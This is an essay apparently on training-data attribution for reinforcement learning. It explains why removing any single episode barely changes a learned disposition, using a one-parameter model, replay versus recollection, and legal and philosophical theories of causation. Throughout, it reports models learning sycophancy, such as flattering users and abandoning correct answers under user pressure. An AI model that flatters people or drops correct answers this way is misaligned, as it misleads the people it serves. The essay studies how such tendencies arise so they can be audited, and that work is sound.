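# When many reinforcement learning episodes reward the same disposition: but-for causation, overdetermination and shared credit

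## How many episodes come to teach one disposition, and what it means to remove one

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader (a person or a program) scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. AI companies use it on language models that have already learned to predict text, to make them better at following instructions, writing code or holding a conversation. Training-data attribution is a separate line of research that tries to identify which training data produced a given behavior. Engineers want to know this for debugging, and safety auditors want to know it when a model behaves in a way that nobody intended.

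When many episodes reward the same disposition, it is hard to attribute the disposition to any one of them. If we delete one episode and retrain, the disposition still appears. The standard measure of influence is therefore near zero for each episode, even though the episodes together produced the disposition. Lawyers and philosophers have long argued about causes with this structure, but their examples involve arsonists, poisoners and voters. Applying their arguments to training runs requires inference, and some of these inferences are weaker than others.

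### Episodes, updates and dispositions

An episode is one attempt by the model at a task, together with the reward it received. The text of the attempt is the rollout, a word that comes from the older literature on game-playing and robot control. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) uses "rollout" for running the policy through one complete episode, where "policy" means the model considered as a rule for choosing actions. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how training alternates between two phases. The current model generates a batch of episodes, and then the algorithm updates the model on that batch. The updated model generates the next batch.

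The update itself is simple in its basic form, an algorithm with the name REINFORCE. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks it into three factors:

change in parameters = α · (G − b) · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here α is the step size and G is the episode's reward. The baseline b is roughly the expected reward, so G − b (the "advantage") is positive when the episode went better than usual. The last factor is the direction to move the parameters to make action a more probable in situation s. Updates of this type are called policy-gradient updates.

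The last factor also depends on how unexpected the action was. Suppose the model has two options, to flatter the user or not, and flatters with probability p. Then an update on a flattering answer moves the log-odds of flattery by α(G − b)(1 − p). The term 1 − p is 0.9 when p = 0.1 and 0.01 when p = 0.99. An action that earns a good reward therefore moves the model a lot if it was surprising, but barely at all if the model would almost always have taken it. This is a large part of why single episodes come to matter so little.

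A disposition is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations. One measures it by running the model on a fixed set of prompts and recording how often the behavior appears.

### Why different tasks reward the same tendency

A grader might score agreeable answers slightly higher than blunt ones. In one episode a user wants comments on a poem, in another a user shows off a business plan, and in a third a user insists on the wrong date for a battle. The tasks have almost no content in common, but in each one the warmer of two comparable answers scores a bit higher, and the update makes that answer a bit more likely. The parameters that make an answer warm about poems overlap with those that make it warm about business plans, so the small changes add up. After some thousands of episodes, the model flatters people on subjects that never came up in training. This can happen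 even if no rollout looks objectionable on its own.

Something like this probably happens in practice. The tendency is called sycophancy, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier work in which some forms of it grew stronger after training on human preferences, possibly because the preferences favored agreeable answers. According to the paper, researchers often can't tell whether the learned reward, the optimization algorithm or their combination amplifies it.

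Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) report in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* that during one stage of training, the rate at which the open model OLMo 3 dropped a correct answer under pressure from the user rose from 12% to 32%. When they searched the data for that stage, they found only 11 conversations in which a user corrected a fact, and none of them contained sycophantic agreement. That stage trained on pairs of better and worse answers rather than on episodes, so it is only an analogy for reinforcement learning, but it shows that training can produce a tendency that no example in the data displays.

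In a case that did involve reinforcement learning, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) connects the habit to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. As mentions rose in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without it, so the habit had spread beyond the condition that earned the reward. This is a company's account of its own models, and the evidence for the spread is two curves rising together. Still, it seems unlikely that anyone could trace the habit to a single episode.

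### Removing one episode

The oldest measure of a training example's influence is to leave it out and see what changes. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, trace the idea to the statisticians Cook and Weisberg, who in 1982 gave it the name "case deletion diagnostics". Hammoudeh and Lowd define leave-one-out influence as a difference in a model's error on a test example. For a disposition the natural counterpart is a difference in behavior. Write B for the probability of the behavior on the fixed prompts:

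influence of episode i = B(model trained on all episodes) − B(model trained without the update from episode i)

An influence of 0.02 means that the behavior is two percentage points more common than it would have been if only this episode had taught the model nothing. The comparison leaves every other episode that rewarded the same behavior in the training run.

Measuring the difference for each of n episodes takes n + 1 training runs. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that estimating a single example's influence to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² runs, because training is random and two runs on identical data differ. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit of answering one nonsense word with another. Three runs with the same settings but different random seeds ended with the habit appearing on 100%,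 40% and 70% of the test prompts. Variation that large would hide the effect of one rollout among thousands.

It also isn't obvious what it means for training to have "otherwise run on" without an episode, because each episode changes the model that generates the later ones. Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, removes an episode by setting the weight of its update to zero. The episode still happened, and everything before it stays as it was, but the model learns nothing from it. Training can then continue in two ways: replay trains the altered model on the later episodes exactly as logged, while recollection has the altered model generate new ones.

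Rege illustrates the choice with a learner that picks twice between two slot-machine arms. Suppose, with made-up numbers in Rege's update rule, that arm 1 always pays, arm 0 never does, the learner starts at even odds, and the step size is 0.5. The learner pulls arm 1, gets paid, and now favors arm 1 with probability 0.73. It pulls arm 1 again and ends at 0.84. If the first update is removed under replay, the second pull is still of arm 1, so the learner ends at 0.73 and the influence of the first pull is 0.11. Under recollection, the learner makes its second choice at even odds, and half the time it pulls arm 0 and learns nothing. Averaging over the possible second pulls, both with and without the first update, gives an influence of 0.20. This is larger because the first pull also made a second rewarding pull more likely, an effect that replay leaves out. In another of Rege's examples, the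 two quantities have opposite signs.

### The but-for test and the two fires

The but-for test in law is a yes-or-no version of the same measurement. Under this test, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) formally defines a factor X as a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome occurred and X could have taken another value that would have prevented it.

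The but-for test doesn't specify what replaces the act it removes, a gap much like the choice between replay and recollection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a defendant who destroys a ship's life preserver, after which a sailor drowns for lack of one. Whether the sailor would have drowned but for the defendant's act depends on what we assume would have happened instead, since the sea might have destroyed the life preserver anyway.

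Redundancy is the more serious problem for the but-for test. Two fires, started by different people, merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have burned down. The house would have burned without the first fire, so the first fire was not a but-for cause. The same is true of the second, so the test implies that neither fire caused the house to burn down. Courts find that conclusion absurd and refuse to draw it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although some philosophers, including David Lewis, have said they are uncertain about such cases.

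### Three ways for a cause to be redundant

The two fires are an example of overdetermination, in which more causes are present than are needed to produce the outcome. Discussions of overdetermination often group together situations that an auditor should distinguish.

In the fires example, each cause is enough by itself. In Dyrkolbotn's version, Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. An investigator who looked at only one woman's act would conclude that it fully explained the death.

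When contributions exceed a threshold, removing one may not change the outcome. Notes at adambrown.info on the legal scholar Richard Wright's work describe seven polluters who each discharge one unit of pollution, where five units are enough to cause the injury. No single unit was necessary or anywhere near sufficient. The notes apply the same reasoning to a candidate who needs 51 votes and gets 70. The candidate would still win without any one of those votes, or any 19, but would lose without 20. Dyrkolbotn observes that most people would still agree that a person who voted for the winner contributed to the win, and that they defend this by imagining a closer race in which that one vote decided it.

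Preemption is a different case, in which one cause produces the effect and a backup would have produced it if the first had been absent. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's accurate throw passes through the place where the bottle used to be. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails the but-for test, just as each fire does. But almost nobody thinks the two throwers are on a par, because Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't. Removing one throw at a time can't show this difference, because the bottle breaks either way. We have to look at what actually happened, which is that Billy's rock never touched the glass.

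Many similar episodes are mostly like the votes. They are very rarely like the fires, because a single policy-gradient update is almost always far too small to create a disposition. Thousands of such updates together do create it, and there are usually more of them than necessary. If 3,000 flattery-rewarding episodes were enough to make the model flatter most users, and training contained 5,000, then any one of them is as dispensable as one vote out of 70.

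The comparison with votes is an inference, and it is imperfect. An election result is all-or-nothing, but a probability of flattery can shift slightly, so an episode's true influence will typically be tiny rather than exactly zero. Episodes also differ in size, unlike votes, and early episodes affect which later ones occur, whereas votes don't generate later votes. This last difference allows some preemption. Suppose that episodes about essay feedback made the model a flatterer early on, and that a later batch of customer-service tasks would have done the same. If the essay episodes were removed, the customer-service episodes would make the model a flatterer instead, although they had little effect in the actual run because it already was one.

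### The auditor's problem

Suppose an auditor wants to know why a model flatters its users. With an unlimited budget, the auditor computes the exact leave-one-out influence of every episode in the training run and finds that nearly all of them are close to zero. The model didn't flatter users before training, but no episode's influence accounts for the change.

Worse, the list doesn't separate the episodes that rewarded flattery from the ones that had nothing to do with it. An arithmetic exercise also scores about zero, just as each person who stayed home on election day made as little difference as each of the 70 who voted for the winner. Adding up the scores doesn't help either, because removing all 70 votes changes the result, yet their individual influences sum to zero. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that groups of related training examples often have a combined influence larger than the sum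 of their individual influences. Nautiyal found a group effect of this sort in an earlier version of the setup, where deleting all the rollouts that had earned a bonus for the nonsense word and retraining lowered the rate of the habit by between 0.15 and 0.35, while deleting an equally large random set of other rollouts changed nothing.

There are four views of what caused the disposition. The first is that only but-for causes count, in which case the zeros are correct and no single episode caused it. The second is that every episode that contributed is a cause, even if the model would have learned the disposition without it. The NESS test and the degree of responsibility are two ways to define "contributed" precisely. The third is that the episodes share the credit, which a formula such as the Shapley value can divide among them. The fourth is that the cause is the whole group of episodes,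 or the reward rule they shared, rather than any single episode. OpenAI's engineers acted on something close to this last view when they dealt with the goblins. They removed the reward signal that favored creature words and filtered the training data for those words.

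## Why removing one episode changes almost nothing

The zeros on the auditor's list follow from how policy-gradient training works, and a learner with a single parameter is enough to show why. We can calculate by hand what happens to this learner when we remove one episode, or half of them. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody measured them on a language model, and some features of real training change them a good deal.

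### A learner with one parameter

Suppose that on every prompt the learner either flatters or doesn't, and that it flatters with probability

p = sigmoid(θ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

The parameter θ is the log-odds of flattery, so θ = 0 means p = 0.5 and θ = 4.6 means p is about 0.99. A flattering answer earns a reward of 1 and any other answer earns 0. Without a baseline, REINFORCE raises θ by η(1 − p) after a flattering answer, where η is the step size, and leaves θ alone after any other answer. Flattering answers come up with probability p, so the average update per episode is

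average change in θ = η · p(1 − p)

This is small when p is near 0, because the learner rarely flatters and so there is little to reward. It is also small when p is near 1, because the learner earns the reward nearly every time but learns little from each one.

*Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analyzes the same kind of learner to explain why reinforcement learning sometimes stalls. It compares this with supervised learning, where a teacher supplies the right answer every time and the corresponding factor is 1 − p instead of p(1 − p). Reinforcement learning has the extra p because the learner has to produce the behavior itself before the behavior can be rewarded.

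If the steps are small, we can treat training as smooth motion in which θ moves at speed ηp(1 − p). The number of episodes needed to get from θ₀ to θ_T is then

T = [h(θ_T) − h(θ₀)] / η, with h(θ) = e^θ − e^(−θ) + 2θ

For η = 0.1, p takes about 2,164 episodes to rise from 0.01 to 0.99. It takes 949 episodes to reach 0.10, only 266 more to reach 0.90, and another 949 to reach 0.99.

### One update less

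Now suppose that one of the 2,164 episodes teaches the learner nothing, where otherwise it would have delivered the average update. From then on the learner is one step behind. Its speed depends only on θ, so it passes through the same values of θ as before, one episode late, and finishes where the full run stood one episode before the end. The final θ is therefore lower by the size of the last step:

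loss in final θ = η · p_T(1 − p_T)

Here p_T is the probability at the end of training. The formula doesn't depend on when the skipped update occurred, so the loss would be the same whether it was the fifth or the two-thousandth.

With η = 0.1 and p_T = 0.99, the loss in θ is 0.00099. A small change in θ changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, so the final probability falls by about 0.00001. The learner flatters once less in 100,000 answers. If we compute this for every episode and add up the results, we get 0.021, which is about 2% of the 0.98 that training added. (The Shapley value, by contrast, hands out the full 0.98.)

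The number of episodes explains only part of why each one has so little effect. Suppose training stops halfway, after 1,082 episodes, when p has just reached 0.5. Removing one average update then lowers the final probability by 0.00625, more than 600 times as much as in the full run, although the run is only half as long. Summed over all 1,082 episodes, these effects come to 6.8, nearly 14 times the 0.49 that training has added by then. The sum is so large because each early update makes later rewards more frequent, so the same gain counts toward the influence of many episodes. After another 1,082 episodes of the same training, the effect of removing any one of these updates has shrunk to almost nothing.

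Nobody could detect an effect of 0.00001 by rerunning the training with fresh random draws. The learner's first flattering answer takes 100 episodes on average, but in about one run in twenty it takes more than 300. Random variation of this kind typically shifts the whole rise of p by a little over 200 episodes and the final probability by around 0.002. Just bringing the random error in each average down to the size of the effect would take roughly 50,000 reruns with the episode and as many without it.

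### Saturation

The effect of one episode shrinks because the behavior saturates. Once p is close to 1, neither further reward nor the loss of a little reward changes the learner much. The final factor p_T(1 − p_T) expresses this. When the reward is either 0 or 1, p(1 − p) is also the variance of the reward, and in that form the result extends to learners with many parameters.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that the average update for a prompt becomes tiny whenever the model's answers to that prompt all earn about the same reward. Writing V for the expected reward on the prompt, their bound is

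size of the gradient of V ≤ 6 · L · γ · (standard deviation of the reward)^(2/3)

where L is the length of the answer in tokens and γ measures how strongly the parameters can move the model's outputs. The bound doesn't depend on whether the reward is high or low. A model that always flatters and always gets rewarded learns almost nothing from the prompt, and neither does a model that never flatters and so never finds out that flattery pays.

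They proved a similar result for PPO (proximal policy optimization), which makes several updates on each batch of episodes while limiting how far the model can move. They also addressed the objection that optimizers such as Adam rescale small gradients. Adam rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt whose rewards hardly vary still contributes little compared with the other prompts.

Razin and colleagues worried mostly about prompts on which a model is stuck with a poor reward. In three of the seven datasets they examined, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base, many prompts had nearly constant rewards well below the best possible, and reinforcement learning had little effect on those prompts. They doubted that the gradient often vanishes just because a language model's output has become predictable, since a model can usually word an answer in many ways. But a disposition can saturate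 even when its wording varies. If a model flatters in a thousand different phrasings and the grader scores them all equally, the reward stays constant. Applying their theorem to dispositions in this way is an inference, but it seems fairly safe.

### An early success and a late one

So far the missing update has been an average, but a real training log records whether the learner flattered in each episode. Without a baseline, an episode without flattery gets no reward and produces no update, so removing it has no effect. Removing an episode with flattery takes away an update of η(1 − p_s), where p_s is the probability of flattery at the time.

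Under recollection, where the later episodes are new ones, the effect on the final parameter is, to a first approximation,

loss in final θ, recollection = η · p_T(1 − p_T) / p_s

We divide by p_s because all of the learning comes from flattering episodes. If the learner flatters once in 100 attempts, one flattering episode produces all the learning that the formula for the average update spreads over 100 episodes, so removing it sets training back by about 100 episodes. Removing a flattering episode at p_s = 0.99 sets training back by about one. Removing the early episode lowers the final probability by about 0.001, and removing the late one lowers it by about 0.00001. The early episode's effect is a hundred times larger but still far too small to account for a disposition.

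Under replay, where the later episodes stay as logged, the result is different:

loss in final θ, replay = η(1 − p_T)

Under replay, the effect does not depend on p_s, so an early success has exactly the same effect as a late one. Each flattering answer in the log raises θ by η(1 − p), the other answers do nothing, and the final θ depends only on how many flattering answers the log contains. Replay makes the rest of training resemble the supervised learning that Schaul and colleagues used for comparison, where the examples arrive whether or not the learner would have produced them. As with the two slot-machine arms, replay leaves out the later successes that an early one makes more likely, and here those account for most of the early success's effect. For a success at p_s = 0.01, the effect is 99 times as large under recollection as under replay.

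Both formulas contain the factor 1 − p_T, so both effects vanish as the behavior saturates.

### Removing a tenth of the episodes, or half

The choice of continuation matters even more when many episodes are missing. Suppose we remove a random sample of episodes from the whole run. With η = 0.1 and the same 2,164 episodes as before, the final probability of flattery is as follows.

| Share of episodes removed | Final p under recollection | Final p under replay |
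|---|---|---|
| None | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 10% | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| 25% | 0.979 | 0.986 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.979 |
| 75% | 0.021 | 0.951 |

Under recollection, removing a quarter of the episodes makes almost no difference, but removing half of them halves the rate of flattery. This happens because p changes slowly for long stretches at the start and end of training. The last 949 episodes only moved p from 0.90 to 0.99, so the learner can lose 44% of its episodes and still flatter nine times out of ten. The next 266 removals take p from 0.90 down to 0.10. An auditor who removed a random 10% of this run would conclude that the episodes hardly mattered, even though removing 60% would nearly eliminate the disposition.

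Under replay, the disposition survives the loss of three quarters of the episodes. About half of the 2,164 logged answers are flattering, and most of those come from after the learner had become a flatterer. They stay in the log and train an altered learner that would hardly ever have produced them. Because the altered learner gives these answers such low probability, each one changes it a lot. Plain replay can therefore badly understate the effect of a large group of episodes. Weighting each logged answer by how likely the altered learner would have been to give it reduces the problem. In this example, it would restore the re-collection figures on average.

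### When replay and recollection disagree

Rege studies the difference between the two continuations in general. His main formula splits an episode's recollection influence into the replay influence averaged over all the ways training could have continued and a correction for how the episode changes which continuations are likely. The correction disappears if the later data don't depend on the learner, as in ordinary supervised training.

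Rege proves that even a thorough set of replays cannot, in general, recover the correction. He constructs environments that generate the same data with the same probabilities and give identical replay results for every possible log. But a change in the learner affects later data by different amounts in these environments, so their recollection influence differs.

The logs are enough, however, if the learner affects later data only through its own choice of actions. One can then reweight each logged continuation by the ratio of its probability under the altered learner to its probability under the original one. A language model trained on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed grader seems to meet this condition, though this is an inference. In practice, the ratio would be a product of one factor for each later answer, so over thousands of episodes the estimate would probably be extremely noisy.

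Rege's proof that the two influences can have opposite signs uses a learner with two slot-machine arms, but its update rule divides the reward by the probability of the chosen arm, so rewarding an unlikely choice produces a very large step. In a version where both arms always give a reward, the learner starts with probability 0.25 of pulling arm 1, pulls it, gets the reward, and moves to 0.5. The second update has a very large step size of 2. Without the first update, the learner would still be at 0.25 for the second pull.

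Under replay, the second pull stays as logged. If it was arm 1, the altered learner gets a bigger push toward arm 1, because it was less likely to pull that arm. If it was arm 0, the altered learner gets a smaller push away from arm 1. Either way, it ends with a higher probability of pulling arm 1 than the original learner, so the influence of the first update is negative, about −0.011 on average. Under recollection, the influence is +0.23, because the altered learner pulls arm 1 only a quarter of the time instead of half, and this outweighs the other effects.

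The sign flip can't happen in the sigmoid example with η = 0.1. Adding or removing one flattering answer in the log never reverses the order of two learners there, so both influences are always positive. The flip needs large steps. Rege also proves that when the steps are small and the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, the gap between the influences is of order η².

It would be a mistake to take this as a license to use replay for whole training runs. In the sigmoid example the gap for a single success is

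gap in θ = η(1 − p_T)(p_T/p_s − 1)

If only a few episodes follow, p_T is close to p_s, so the last bracket is of order η and the gap is of order η², as Rege's result requires. But over a run that takes p from 0.01 to 0.99, the bracket for an early success is 98. The gap is then of order η, like the influence, and makes up nearly all of the influence. Smaller steps don't change this, because the learner then needs more of them to acquire the disposition.

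Rege's explicit bound reflects this, because it grows with the number of remaining episodes and with the total of the remaining step sizes. It also contains 1/c³, where c is the distance that the probabilities keep from 0 and 1. With the numbers of the sigmoid example it comes to about 3 billion, while the actual gap is around 0.001. (The example doesn't strictly meet the conditions anyway, since it uses a different update rule and a step size about ten times the permitted maximum.)

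One compromise is to let the altered learner influence the data for a limited number of episodes, then draw the rest as the original learner would have, given the history so far. Rege gives an exact formula for what this leaves out. For the first success in the sigmoid example, a window of 100 episodes recovers about a tenth of the full recollection effect, while a window of 949 episodes, which lasts until p reaches 0.10, recovers about nine tenths. The window has to cover the period when the behavior is still rare, which could be a large part of training if the disposition took a long time to appear.

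### Estimating the effect without retraining

In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) try to predict the influence of a single training record from one run. A record is one action in one situation, used in one particular update, so it is usually smaller than an episode. The quantity they predict, RL-LOO, is the change in some measure of the final model when that record is removed and training continues with freshly generated data. This is leave-one-out influence under recollection, with the sign reversed.

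Their estimator, RL-IF, tracks how a small disturbance to the parameters carries through the rest of training. It separates the optimization effect, which is the change in what the model learns from the same data, from the sampling effect, which is the change in which data the model collects. In the sigmoid example, if θ is slightly higher, each reward raises it by less, so the optimization effect shrinks the disturbance at a rate of ηp²(1 − p). The learner also flatters more often and collects more rewards, so the sampling effect grows the disturbance at a rate of ηp(1 − p)². The ratio of the sampling effect to the optimization effect is (1 − p)/p. When flattery is rare, at p = 0.01, the sampling effect is 99 times as large, and at p = 0.99 the optimization effect is 99 times as large.

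Liu and colleagues, by contrast, derive a bound on how much the sampling effect adds and find that in practice it is often small compared with the optimization effect. The bound assumes that the step size falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the record appeared. In the sigmoid example the step size is constant, and learning a rare behavior would be very slow if it fell this quickly. The theorem doesn't contradict the example, because it doesn't cover this kind of training.

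For their main test, they trained two simulated robots, "Ant" and "HalfCheetah", for two consecutive rounds. They drew 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, removed each subset in turn, and retrained 32 times with newly generated data. The rank correlation between the sum of the estimated influences in a subset and the average change was about 0.19 for Ant and 0.22 for HalfCheetah. Leaving out the sampling effect gave almost the same figures. The correlations for TracIn, an older method that compares gradients without following the rest of training, were 0.06 and 0.14.

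These correlations are better than chance but modest. A rank correlation of 0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation in the ranking, and the tests covered two rounds of training, while the robots' full runs lasted 500. Subsets were tested because, according to Liu and colleagues, removing a single record often changes the final behavior negligibly, and the randomness of retraining drowns out the change. This is what we would expect from the sigmoid example.

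Liu and colleagues did test single records on FrozenLake, a small grid world, using 256 retraining runs and again letting the later data change. The full estimate had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured effects, compared with 0.46 for the version without the sampling effect. The margins of error are wide, about 0.16 for the weaker version, so the difference is suggestive at best, though it is consistent with sampling mattering more in some tasks than in others. They point out that FrozenLake used a step size 50 times as large as the robot tasks did and had a much less sharply curved loss, but they do not determine when the sampling effect becomes dominant.

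The effect of removing a single record is much easier to predict under replay, where the later data is held fixed. In *RL-IF*'s replay comparison, the estimates closely track the results of actual retraining, and the agreement declines only slowly as the number of rounds goes from one to five. An earlier workshop paper, *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also reports a strong correlation under replay. With fixed data, there is much less randomness to hide a tiny effect. The single-record effects therefore seem to be real and, at least under replay, partly predictable.

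Liu and colleagues also used the estimates to discard records that seemed harmful, then retrained on the rest. Across six control tasks, this reduced the data needed to match standard training by 43% on average. On Ant, it raised the best average reward from 734 to 1,643, though with a standard error of 409. They also report faster training on a language-model task. These gains are consistent with the near-zero influence of single records because the method removes many records at once and picks ones that push in the same direction.

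An episode's measured effect can change in sign as well as size depending on when it is measured. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, some records looked harmful when judged only by the next update but turned out to be helpful several rounds later. An auditor who scores each episode by its immediate effect could therefore mistake a helpful episode for a harmful one.

### Where the one-parameter example breaks down

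Most practical algorithms subtract a baseline from the reward. In the sigmoid example, this leaves the average update at ηp(1 − p), so the results for average updates still hold, but it changes how much each episode contributes. If the baseline equals the expected reward p, a flattering answer raises θ by η(1 − p)². An answer without flattery earns less than expected, so it also raises θ, by ηp². At p = 0.99, the flattering answer adds 0.00001 and the other adds 0.098. A rare late episode in which the learner fails to flatter therefore reinforces flattery almost 10,000 times as much as a typical episode in which it flatters, and an auditor who searched only the rewarded episodes would miss it.

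Many training setups also penalize the model for moving away from its starting point, using a measure of difference between probability distributions called KL divergence. With a penalty of strength β, the average update in the sigmoid example becomes

average change in θ = η · p(1 − p) · [1 − β(θ − θ₀)]

θ now settles at θ₀ + 1/β, no matter how many episodes training includes. If training goes on long enough, a learner that missed an episode ends up at the same value as one that didn't, and the influence of early episodes fades toward zero. Even removing half the episodes makes little difference, provided enough remain for θ to reach that value.

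Standard PPO uses clipping, which stops it from raising an answer's probability further once that probability has risen by more than a set fraction, say 20%, within one round. Suppose a batch contains 30 flattering answers and any 20 would be enough to reach the limit. Removing one then has no lasting effect on that round, even if flattery is still rare and far from saturated. So clipping can create redundancy early in training, when the sigmoid example has the least redundancy. It also makes the effect of a removal change abruptly at the limit, which is why Liu and colleagues built their method on a version of PPO without clipping.

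Competition between behaviors is the most serious omission, because it can make a single episode matter a lot. Schaul and colleagues studied a learner with two tasks that share a parameter, so that progress on one tends to hurt the other. They found regions where only one task improves while the other stalls or gets worse, followed by long plateaus before the learner starts improving on the second task. Starts where the two tasks were nearly balanced were the least likely to lead to the slowest plateaus. This suggests that an early episode that tips the balance could delay the second behavior past the end of training, although they didn't test removing episodes.

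A small extension of the sigmoid example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the learner has two ways to flatter, praising the user and agreeing with the user, plus a neutral answer. Each kind of flattery starts at a probability of 0.01 and earns a reward of 1. With average updates, the two rise together, and each is at 0.495 when their combined probability reaches 0.99. Now suppose the learner happens to praise the user in the first episode and is rewarded, and all later updates are average. Praise gets slightly ahead, so it is rewarded more often and pulls further ahead. When the combined probability reaches 0.99, praise is at 0.79 and agreement at 0.20.

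Removing that one episode would change the rate of praise by about 0.30 but hardly change the overall rate of flattery. The auditor would therefore find an influence near zero if the fixed prompts measure flattery in general, but not if they measure praise. In an actual run, other lucky successes in the first few hundred episodes would also affect the outcome, so it would be hard to predict which ones would matter.

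## The view that only a difference-making episode is a cause

On this view, the auditor's list of zeros is correct. If the model would flatter people just as much without a given episode, that episode didn't make it a flatterer.

This strict view is easier to defend than it may look. A leave-one-out score predicts what would happen if one episode were removed and the model retrained, so anyone with enough computing power could test whether the score is wrong. The auditor doesn't have to decide which episodes belong together or adopt a theory of how to divide credit fairly. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider simplicity the measure's biggest strength, since even a layperson can understand it.

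An influence of zero is also useful to know. Suppose the auditor finds a rollout in which the model calls a dreadful sonnet a masterpiece and the grader gives it full marks. If that rollout's influence is zero, the company would pay for a new training run without it and get a model that is just as sycophantic.

### Lewis on making a difference

The philosophical background is the counterfactual theory of causation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) describes its best-known version, which David Lewis published in 1973. Lewis thought of a cause as "something that makes a difference", and on his definition an event e causally depends on an event c if c is a but-for cause of e.

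Lewis decides what would have happened without c by considering the possible worlds that differ least from the actual one. Typically these share the actual past until just before c, when a small violation of the laws of nature (a "miracle") prevents it. Removing an episode in Rege's sense similarly leaves the earlier training unchanged and suspends the algorithm's rule for one update. The comparison is an inference, but it makes leave-one-out influence a natural counterpart of causal dependence.

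Lewis later extended the definition to chance events, so that e depends on c if the chance of e would have been much lower without c. This version suits dispositions, which are probabilities. In the saturated sigmoid example, removing one average update lowers the chance of a flattering answer by about 0.00001, which is too small a drop to count as dependence.

But Lewis never claimed that every cause has to pass this test. He took dependence to be sufficient for causation, and the strict view makes it necessary as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two assassins. Assassin A shoots a dictator, and assassin B, who was also taking aim, holds fire on seeing A pull the trigger. The death doesn't depend on A's taking aim, because B would have fired instead. Lewis's solution for cases like this was to look for a chain. The bullet in flight depends on A's taking aim,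 and the death depends on the bullet, since by then B has already held fire. A's taking aim is therefore a cause of the death. (The encyclopedia also cites a 2021 paper by Northcott for the claim that such cases don't undermine the simple test after all.)

Chains of dependence don't always help with training runs. The model in the flattery example learned to flatter from essay feedback, before a batch of customer-service tasks that would have taught it the same thing. Its flattery halfway through training depends on the essay episodes as a group. But its final flattery doesn't depend on its flattery halfway through, because the customer-service tasks would have taught it to flatter anyway. The chain breaks at the second link, as it does for Suzy and Billy, where Billy's rock is already in the air when Suzy's hits the bottle.

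In *Causation as Influence*, Lewis (2004) responded to cases like Suzy and Billy by asking when and how the effect would have occurred, as well as whether it would have. One event influences another if a range of modest changes to the first would lead to changes in the second. If Suzy had thrown a slightly different rock, the bottle would have shattered slightly differently. The same change to Billy's rock would have made practically no difference.

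This nearly reverses the strict verdict when applied to episodes. If the grader had given one flattering answer a reward of 0.5 instead of 1, the final probability of flattery would have been different, perhaps in the fifth decimal place. Every flattering episode therefore has some influence, but so does an arithmetic exercise that happens to slightly change a shared parameter. Lewis recognized that even a distant planet's gravity slightly alters the path of Suzy's rock, which raises the same sort of problem. He thought we can usually neglect such differences, and can compare their sizes when the real cause also makes only a small difference.

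Which episodes count as causes on the strict view depends on how we describe the outcome. No single episode made a difference to whether the model flatters most users, but a great many made a difference to whether it flatters with a probability of 0.99000 or 0.98999. A defender of the view therefore needs a threshold for how large a difference must be to count, and an auditor would have to choose that threshold on practical grounds.

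### Predicting what a deletion would do

Researchers in data attribution can pursue much the same idea without deciding what counts as a cause. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) defines predictive data attribution as the task of finding a quick way to calculate how a model would have turned out with different training data. Each training example has a weight of 1 if it stays in the data and 0 if it doesn't. A method succeeds if its predictions match the results of retraining.

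Randomness limits how well any such method can do. Nautiyal's three runs gave very different results with identical settings, and a method that knows only the data can at best predict the average over such runs. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this limit by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice. They ask how this specific model would have behaved if its data had been different. That seems to be the right question for an auditor investigating a model that a company has already released.

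Their method, MAGIC, calculates how fast the model's output f changes as each example's weight wᵢ changes. This rate is the influence function. The prediction for a deletion is then

predicted output = actual output − sum of ∂f/∂wᵢ over the deleted examples

MAGIC computes these derivatives exactly by working backward through the training run, one update at a time. Earlier methods only approximated them for neural networks. To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random subsets of the training data and retrained. When they deleted 1% of an image classifier's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions got worse as the deletions approached 20%, because a derivative is only reliable for small changes.

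The calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model, and one has to repeat it for each quantity of interest. A disposition is a single number, so in principle one calculation would cover every episode, whereas literal leave-one-out needs a separate training run for each episode.

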